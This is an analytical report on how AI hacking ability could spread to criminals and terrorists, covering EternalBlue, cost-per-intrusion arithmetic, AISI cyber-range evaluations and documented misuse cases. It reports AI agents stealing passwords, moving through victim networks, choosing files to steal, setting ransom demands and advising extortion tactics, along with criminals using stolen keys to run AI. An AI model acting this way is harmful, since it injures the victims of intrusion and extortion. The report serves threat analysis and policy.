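# Keeping powerful AI hacking capabilities from criminals and terrorists: how they spread, how access is controlled, and what rival states have in common

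## Hacking, AI models and the groups outside government that might use them

Hacking means breaking into computers and networks without the owner's permission. The difficult kinds have long depended on the few researchers who could find an unknown flaw in widely used software and turn it into a working attack, and the few operators who could then move through a large network for weeks without setting off an alarm. AI models can now do much of this work, including finding flaws, writing attack code and carrying out long intrusions in simulated networks. The companies that build the strongest models, and some governments, have started to limit who may use them, chiefly to keep the ability away from non-state actors, meaning people and groups outside any government, such as criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and individuals working alone. How well these limits work depends partly on rival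 states. The United States and China both build powerful models and run large hacking operations, so a restriction that one adopts and the other ignores may achieve little.

### How an intrusion goes

An intruder first needs a way in. Often that is a person, such as an employee who types a password into a fake login page. Otherwise it is usually a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an attacker break its security. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what the attacker wants. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, a correction that users install, usually as part of an ordinary update. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Zero-days are valuable because even a diligent owner has little protection against an exploit for one. Older flaws also stay useful to attackers for a long time, because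 a patch protects only the machines it is installed on.

The first machine intruders break into is rarely the one they want. They collect passwords, work out how the network fits together and move on until they reach something worth having. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, does this automatically. Spies then copy files and try to stay unnoticed, while saboteurs wipe disks or halt machinery. Criminals often use ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that only the attackers can unlock them. Many gangs copy the files first so that they can also threaten to publish them.

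Criminals then have to get paid, which is difficult because they must negotiate with the victim, collect the money (normally in cryptocurrency) and launder it. An attacker who only wants to destroy things can skip these steps.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by a large international team, describes a similar chain and finds AI useful at several of its steps, though more at some than others. Models were best at finding vulnerabilities and writing code. In the final of a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2025, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted.

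### Models, weights and who holds them

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. Making a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the first phase of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights can be copied onto a hard drive, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

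A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. Customers send every request over the internet to computers controlled by the developer or a partner, which lets the developer add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers, and shut down accounts that show suspicious patterns. When somebody finds a way around these measures, the developer can close the gap for every user at once.

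Almost none of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The user runs it on a private machine or a rented server, the developer never sees the requests, and further training can remove the model's refusals. A release also can't be undone. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated ones can still get the model if anyone else has kept it. Open-weight models are useful, so companies still publish them. Researchers can study their inner workings, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside firm, and people with little money can adapt one to a language that the big services neglect. By early 2026, open-weight models were matching closed ones in under a year, a delay called the open-weight lag. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could also run it privately and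 remove its refusals.

Much of the argument over access stems from the fact that a developer can ban a customer but can't stop someone who already has the model file from using it.

### The non-state actors

Ransomware gangs want money, and the successful ones have plenty of it. In the larger gangs, a core group writes the malware (malicious software) and rents it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and hand over a share of the ransom. Gangs can usually buy the skills they lack, and other criminals sell them stolen passwords and ready-made access to company networks.

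Fraud networks also want money, but they mostly get it by deceiving people, with fake investment sites, false romances and forged messages from the victim's boss. They need many workers and persuasive text in many languages, and they have had less use for exploits.

Terrorist groups want to spread fear and get attention, and often to kill people. They use the internet mostly for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, and few have shown much hacking skill. But they don't need a ransom, so a victim's refusal to pay or the difficulty of laundering money wouldn't stop them. Hacktivists hack to publicize a political cause. They deface websites, leak embarrassing documents or flood servers with junk traffic to knock them offline. They generally have small budgets, and their skills range from poor to excellent.

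Individuals are the hardest to generalise about. Some are teenagers showing off, some have a grudge, and a few are insiders whose jobs give them access that outsiders would struggle to get. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, was one such insider. In 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison for selling his employer's secret exploit components to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice.

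AI probably makes more difference to people who have a motive but lack skill and money than to rich gangs, which could already hire experts. Bengio and colleagues report that underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware that lower the skill an attacker needs.

Governments blur all these categories. Some use proxies, nominally independent groups that they hire, direct or knowingly tolerate. American prosecutors allege that North Korea has its own officers rob banks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced a 2018 case against Park Jin Hyok. Prosecutors allege that a state hacking team stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and that Park worked for a government front company whose programmers also did work for paying clients around the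 world. A later indictment, which the department also announced, alleges that Park and two other men belonged to units of North Korea's military intelligence agency.

### EternalBlue

The same North Korean team figures in the best-known case of a government losing control of a hacking tool. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying service, built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the way Microsoft Windows shares files across a network. It let an attacker run code remotely on a vulnerable machine. According to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald that drew on former NSA employees, the people using the tool marvelled at its power and the havoc it could cause if it got out. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using the tool for more than five years.

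In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offering others for sale. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the material. Once the NSA learned that the EternalBlue exploit might be among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers found no buyer at auction, and on 14 April they posted the exploit publicly.

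Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, found that criminals were using EternalBlue to spread Adylkuzz before the WannaCry attack made EternalBlue famous. Adylkuzz is malware that makes a victim's computer generate cryptocurrency for somebody else. The WannaCry attack began on 12 May 2017. WannaCry was a ransomware worm that encrypted a computer's files, demanded $300 in bitcoin and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) puts the toll at more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives a lower count of more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries.

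That investigation also gives the best account of the attack's effects on one victim, the National Health Service (NHS) in England. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, for instance because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution and used pen and paper. Health officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled, and in five areas patients had to travel further for emergency care. The damage could have been worse, but that same day a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the worm checked before it encrypted anything, which stopped the locking. Every NHS organisation that was infected had been running Windows without the patch or in a version that Microsoft no longer supported, although the health service's IT agency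 had sent critical alerts in March and April.

Nobody has a firm figure for the worldwide loss. Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack "cost billions" (Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’*, 2017), while a senior American prosecutor put the loss at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. The attackers had collected only about $130,000, in 327 payments, by the middle of June.

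EternalBlue kept working for years on computers whose owners had not installed the patch. NotPetya, a destructive attack of 27 June 2017 that the American and British governments later blamed on the Russian military, also used it. So did the criminals behind Smominru, a network of hijacked computers that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. The Hacker News (2018) put the network's size at more than 526,000 machines, and Silicon Republic, drawing on research by the security firm Proofpoint, put its operators' earnings at more than $3.5 million. Several mining programs still included the exploit in 2019, according to Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue*.

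The evidence only partly supports the common account, in which a state weapon fell into criminal hands and shut down hospitals. The United States attributes WannaCry to North Korea, which denies it, and no court has tested the charges against Park. If the attribution is right, the hospitals were harmed by a capability that leaked from one state to another, as were NotPetya's victims. Criminals did gain from the leak, though less than that account suggests. Within weeks they had a free tool that most of them could never have built, and they used it for years, mainly to make modest sums by mining cryptocurrency. No terrorist group is among the well-documented users. EternalBlue was also no longer a zero-day when WannaCry struck, because a patch had been available for two months.

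The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three groups of users during 2025. A customer of a commercial surveillance company had it first. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group in China had put it on a large set of fake finance sites, where it stole from victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Google's researchers do not know how the kit spread, but they suspect a second-hand market in exploits. The security firm iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones and saw similarities to earlier tools from groups linked to the US government (The Hacker News, 2026), though such similarities are weak evidence of the kit's origin. It is better established that an advanced espionage tool reached ordinary thieves in under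 a year. The kit did not work on iPhones with up-to-date software.

### The problem

Fortune (2017) reported that after the WannaCry attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the US government for stockpiling software flaws and compared their leak to the military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Critics replied that Microsoft had sold the faulty software and that, until the day after the attack, it had kept the patch for its oldest systems for customers who paid extra. Smith's comparison also overlooks that an army can see when its missiles are missing, while copying an exploit leaves the original in place, so the owner may not find out for months.

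An AI model that can find software flaws is as easy to copy as EternalBlue once somebody has its weights, and it is harder to defend against. A single patch protected a machine from EternalBlue, but no patch would stop a stolen model from looking for the next flaw. Keeping such models from everyone would hurt the people who write patches, because finding flaws to fix them is much the same work as finding flaws to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow defenders down. The governments that would have to keep these models from criminals and terrorists also mean to go on using the same ability against each other. That gives them a reason to keep the flaws they find secret, as the NSA did for five years with the one behind EternalBlue.

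## How AI lets a small group attack more targets

Skilled intruders are scarce and their time is expensive, so they tend to attack victims with a lot to lose. Many small organisations with poor security have been fairly safe only because breaking into them wouldn't have been profitable. AI weakens this protection by making each attempt cheaper.

Suppose an attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth *V*. The attempt is worthwhile when the average gain, *pV*, is greater than *c*, which is the same as *V* > *c*/*p*. The fraction *c*/*p* is the average cost of one success, since an attacker who succeeds one time in five pays for five attempts per success. For a ransomware gang, *V* is the money it expects to collect. A terrorist group or a hacktivist would count damage or publicity instead, which is hard to value in money, but a lower *c*/*p* still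 brings more targets within their budget.

Ordinary malware already shows what happens when *c* is close to zero. Smominru, a cryptocurrency-mining network that used EternalBlue, earned its operators roughly $7 per hijacked machine, by published estimates. That is too little to justify paying a person to break into each one, but the malware spread at almost no cost per machine. It could spread only to machines with the flaws it exploited. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools and takes many steps on its own, can adapt to each network as a human intruder does. How much difference this makes depends on what each attempt costs and how often attempts succeed.

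### The price of a successful intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the network. If the expert's time costs $100 an hour, an attempt costs $2,000. If 60% of attempts succeed, which is about how often the best models finished the same exercise by mid-2026, a target has to be worth more than about $3,300 for the attack to be profitable on average.

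For comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 for a long run on such a network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic. The run used 100 million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill customers. If such runs also succeeded 60% of the time, an attacker would break even on a target worth only about $140.

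This makes the AI look better than it should, because neither Opus model had finished The Last Ones. Better figures come from Zero Energy, a harder network that AISI used to test two OpenAI models in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Attempt | Cost (*c*) | Assumed chance of success (*p*) | Pays if the target is worth more than (*c*/*p*) |
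|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, 20 hours at $100 | $2,000 | 0.6 | $3,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 100 million tokens | $85 | 0.6 | $140 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run on Zero Energy | $168 | 0.6 | $280 |
| GPT-6 Astra, median run on Zero Energy | $429 | 0.6 | $715 |

The 60% success rate is pessimistic for the last two rows. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78%. However, the AI costs cover only the model's tokens, not the person who sets up the run, the rented servers or the work needed before and after the intrusion. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

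Still, at $168 a run, AI attempts would match the human's $3,300 per success even if only one in 20 worked. A model that fails on one network will often fail there again for the same reason, so an attacker with cheap attempts would usually do better to move on to another victim than to retry.

If we assume, purely for illustration, that targets worth ten times as much are ten times rarer, then the number of targets above the threshold is inversely proportional to the threshold. Lowering it from $3,300 to $280 would multiply that number by about 12. Nearly all the new targets would be small, such as clinics, schools and local firms.

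### Copies, skill and speed

A small group is limited by its number of experts as well as by money. An expert working full time could attempt two 20-hour intrusions a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and a hundred runs started together would cost about $17,000 and mostly finish within a day or so. To use a hundred experts instead, a gang would have to find them, pay them and trust them not to talk to the police. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) contrasts physical weapons, which need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, with software agents, which can replicate without them.

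AI may also reduce the skill attackers need. AISI sorts its hacking exercises by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded beginner to someone with at least ten years in the field. No model could complete the expert exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On Zero Energy, testers gave the models only an objective, and the models worked out the route themselves.

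A beginner with the same model might not do as well against a real company, because they may not notice when the model has gone wrong or know how to avoid leaving traces. AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Even so, in a 2025 assessment the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would put intrusion within reach of more state and non-state actors.

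AI also shortens the time that defenders have to install a patch. Once a maker announces a flaw, attackers can start building an exploit for it, and the faster they build it, the more unpatched machines they find. In the rule, speed raises *p*. The same 2025 assessment forecast that the already short time between a flaw's announcement and its use would shrink further, Tech Monitor reported. The organisations that WannaCry hit had had two months to install the patch. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations to patch within hours. Few small organisations can do that, and some old equipment can't be patched at all.

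Criminals also have to write convincing messages in the victim's language and, after a theft, search the stolen files for the ones the victim would pay to keep private. Dubber and Lazar cite reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that government hacking units were already using language models to translate documents and process stolen mailboxes. This kind of help does little to lower the cost of breaking in, but it can raise *V*, because a gang that understands what it has stolen can demand more.

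### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI uses its collection of these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured in expert human time, before the model's success rate drops below a chosen threshold, here 80%. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

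In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the yearly growth from nearly threefold to about sixfold. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and a 50% success rate, and found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also cites the research group METR, which found a doubling every 4.2 months for software work in general. The three groups chose different tasks and thresholds, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but all three found doubling times of under a year.

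Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026, did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. It is hard to say how much better because the test has too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon for them.

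A real intrusion involves many such tasks in sequence. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) therefore argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that testers should examine the whole chain of an attack. If an agent got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish about 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, but the arithmetic helps explain how modest gains in reliability can lead to sudden success on a long exercise.

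The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it in a 32-step attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor let the models complete roughly the same number of additional steps each time, with no levelling off. An attacker can therefore raise *p* by spending more on each run, though with diminishing returns.

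Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. By July the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those figures come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published them to compare the American models with a Chinese model that performed much worse (CAISI, 2026).

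The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests a narrower skill. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The lowest level is making the program run its faulty code or crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker make the program run any commands they like. The strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

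Less than two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The flaws were old enough that explanations of them might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is a better guide to how a model handles a new flaw, and it is still high. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

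OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level its safety rules call "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had met. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reported more mixed results. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, tests models on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and in a mobile phone's software. It solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from Sol's 17%, but none of those Irregular rates as elite, and Irregular saw no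 successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Zero Energy

By the autumn of 2026 The Last Ones had become too easy. Its replacement, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It has three separate administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automatic protection on individual computers. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted for the attacker to find. The model started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

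AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 in tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had planted. The two models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of original research on its earlier ranges.

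The result is flawed because a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal services without first breaking in. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", as though the intruder already had a foothold, and plans to test the models both with and without that foothold in the next version.

### What the tests leave out

The largest omission from the range results is the initial break-in. The Last Ones begins after the intruder has access, and Zero Energy accidentally did too. An attacker targeting a real company must first find a way in. AI can help with that, but the results don't measure how much.

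Nobody was defending the networks either. In The Last Ones, a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software but had no security team to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. Haigh warned that the result did not prove a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's figures support his warning. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, up from its predecessor's 27%, but scored 52% on tests of avoiding detection, up from 51%.

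The exercise stops once the model has control, so the model doesn't have to find the victim's valuable files, negotiate, collect a ransom or launder the money.

Other omissions make the tests harder than reality. Zero Energy had no forgotten servers, careless users or long-unsupported software, all of which intruders rely on. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI added that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

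### Do the missing steps keep the effect small?

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still expect AI to make little difference. On this view, breaking through a network was never the main thing holding criminals back. They have to get in, stay unnoticed and turn the intrusion into money, and the slowest of these steps limits how fast they can work.

The cost rule can include *k*, the amount the attacker spends after each success, on negotiating and laundering for example. A success then brings in *V* − *k*, so an attempt is profitable when *V* > *k* + *c*/*p*. However cheap the intrusion becomes, the threshold can't fall below *k*. Suppose *k* is $3,000. The threshold is then $6,300 for the human expert and $3,280 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the earlier assumption about how common valuable targets are, the lower threshold only doubles the number of targets worth attacking, compared with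 a twelvefold increase without *k*.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that assembles test networks automatically. The system built 1,148 of them, and leading AI attackers proved much better at making a first break-in than at carrying on through a long series of machines. Dubber and Lazar, who are alarmed about AI attacks, concede that deciding what to do once inside a network was AI's weakest ability in 2025, and that nobody had yet combined the separate abilities into one reliable system. Defenders also gain from better models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes test networks with an AI defender that fights back, since both sides would then benefit from the same improvements. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to whatever people still do better, such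 as recruiting insiders or attacking physical machinery.

Zero Energy has since weakened the objection about long attacks. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens of sustained work across a hardened network, and the model never failed. The objections about access, detection and money still hold, but each applies to some attackers and victims much more than to others.

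For a cryptocurrency miner, *k* is almost zero, because the victim's computer produces the coins and there is nobody to negotiate with. For a saboteur, who isn't trying to collect money, it is zero. The twelvefold figure is therefore closer to the truth for these attackers than the twofold one. Even a ransomware gang can reduce *k* by using models to draft and translate its negotiation messages.

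A gang can often buy access to a target's network. Detection protects only organisations that have someone monitoring their systems. Banks do, but a village school or small dental practice usually doesn't, and better AI defence tools won't help it until someone installs them.

The NCSC's account of attacks since September 2026 partly supports both sides. Attackers had connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools and set them to search for weaknesses in internet-facing systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency found, as the sceptic predicted, that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. But the NCSC also found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheap, and under the cost rule that is enough to bring new victims into range.

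The bottleneck argument is strongest where the victim is well defended and the attacker wants a large payment. It is weakest for small organisations that nobody bothered to attack before, and for attackers who only want to cause damage. Attackers who only want to cause damage still need a way into the victim's systems and a model whose safeguards don't stop them.

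## What criminals and terrorists have done with AI so far

Criminals have been using AI to break into real organisations since at least 2025, and in some attacks in 2026 AI agents did most of the technical work. People still usually choose the victims and collect the money. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that caught customers misusing their models and from security firms that found servers the attackers had left open to the internet. There is much less evidence about terrorist groups than about criminals.

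### Extortion and ransomware

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign had at least 17 targets, including health services, government bodies and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Claude harvested passwords and broke into networks, and the criminal let it decide which files to take. Claude also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

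The same Anthropic report described a seller in Britain who offered ready-made ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person could not have built the difficult parts without Claude.

By 2026 ransomware gangs were using AI agents for the stage of an attack between the break-in and the encryption. The best-documented gang is Aur0ra, whose members probably speak Russian. They ran their agents through Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. The security firm Sophos recovered files from the gang's use of Cursor and worked out which steps people did and which the agents did, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). People broke in and gave the agents login details and objectives. The agents then mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine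 to machine with little supervision. In some networks they gained administrative control. People then launched the ransomware.

Another firm, Gambit Security, traced the agent to ten victim networks in April and May 2026. Reuters confirmed that the gang had breached at least seven companies, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks*. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* that the agent did not always achieve what the gang asked.

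Researchers got a similar view of two bigger gangs, INC and The Gentlemen, from seven servers that their affiliates had left exposed, according to Infobae's *Hackers sin experiencia usan IA para armar bandas de secuestro de datos* (2026). The servers held 8,257 AI messages and data on 62 organisations, about nine of them in health care or pharmaceuticals. The affiliates had spent more than $23,920 on commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is roughly $390 per organisation, in the same range as a run on AISI's test networks, though the comparison is loose because the affiliates may not have broken into all 62. Judging by the logs, a person appears to have approved every step, so the gangs were paying for labour as well as tokens.

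Without the attackers' own files, it is hard to tell whether they used AI. In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware gang 3AM attacked a group of British schools and encrypted 37 machines. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes the attack as part human and part AI, but Bitdefender, the security firm that investigated it, had to infer this from timing. When a command failed, the next version arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attackers had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender concluded that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics*. An experienced intruder pasting in prepared commands might leave a similar pattern, so this is weaker evidence than Aur0ra's files. Police and insurers also struggle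 to measure losses from AI-assisted attacks, because a victim's machines rarely show what the attacker typed into a chatbot.

Criminals have also used AI to negotiate extortion payments. Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company and asked an AI agent how much the company could afford to pay, according to Arutz Sheva's *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית*. The agent suggested about $500,000. When the company replied that such attacks usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, the agent interpreted this as an opening to negotiate and advised the hackers to present the payment as a kind of insurance.

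It is less certain whether all this has produced more attacks. Ransomware groups claimed about 3,000 attacks in the summer of 2026, 20% to 40% more than in the spring by some estimates. Researchers at the security firms Halcyon and ReliaQuest attribute part of the rise to newcomers using AI. ReliaQuest identified the head of one new gang as an inexperienced teenager who had taken more than $800,000 in under two weeks. But the counts come from the gangs' own websites, where some gangs exaggerate, and many victims never admit to an attack. Infobae quotes Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, as saying that people still largely run the successful groups.

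### One operator, many victims

Attackers who work alone often skip encrypting the victim's files and only threaten to publish what they have stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases among the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Some cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The affiliate used these findings, together with data gathered from the code-sharing site GitHub, to get into most of the systems in their confirmed breaches. The search relied on an ordinary scanning program. AI mattered more once a key worked, because AI agents could explore systems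 that the operator often didn't understand.

Another affiliate broke into a company that provides online software and took data belonging to about 200 of its clients. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work. Attacking a supplier like this changes how the cost rule applies, since the attacker pays for one intrusion and gets hundreds of victims to extort.

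The clearest case of AI making an individual attacker more capable is a French-speaking hacktivist who, in the spring of 2026, attacked European political parties, think tanks, media and the companies that provide their software. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Claude helped develop an exploit that worked on at least four sites, using a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The stolen data included lists of party donors and members, and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine on the dark web (hidden sites that need special software to reach) where anyone could look up people connected to the targeted political movement by name. Throughout the month-long campaign, the hacktivist used stolen access keys to run AI on other people's accounts.

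A Russian-speaking extortionist stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The extortionist later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

In all these cases, people still picked the targets, reviewed what the agents collected and decided how to profit from it. Several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic investigated came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more automation did not mean more harm.

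### New flaws and automatic attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many organisations at once. It let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular server administration tool. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

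Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

Attackers automated more of their work in the autumn. In early September Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but it had seen an attack that came close, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to plan and run a password-stealing campaign from there. The campaign took under six hours and compromised thousands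 of credentials belonging to other organisations and users.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported on 16 November that Google's researchers had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left open to the internet. It monitors popular web software for patches, works out which flaw each patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. Stolen data on the server appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education sites. In February 2026, France's cybersecurity agency had written that it knew of no AI-aided attacks on French targets (*Un seuil important a été dépassé*, Journal de l'Économie).

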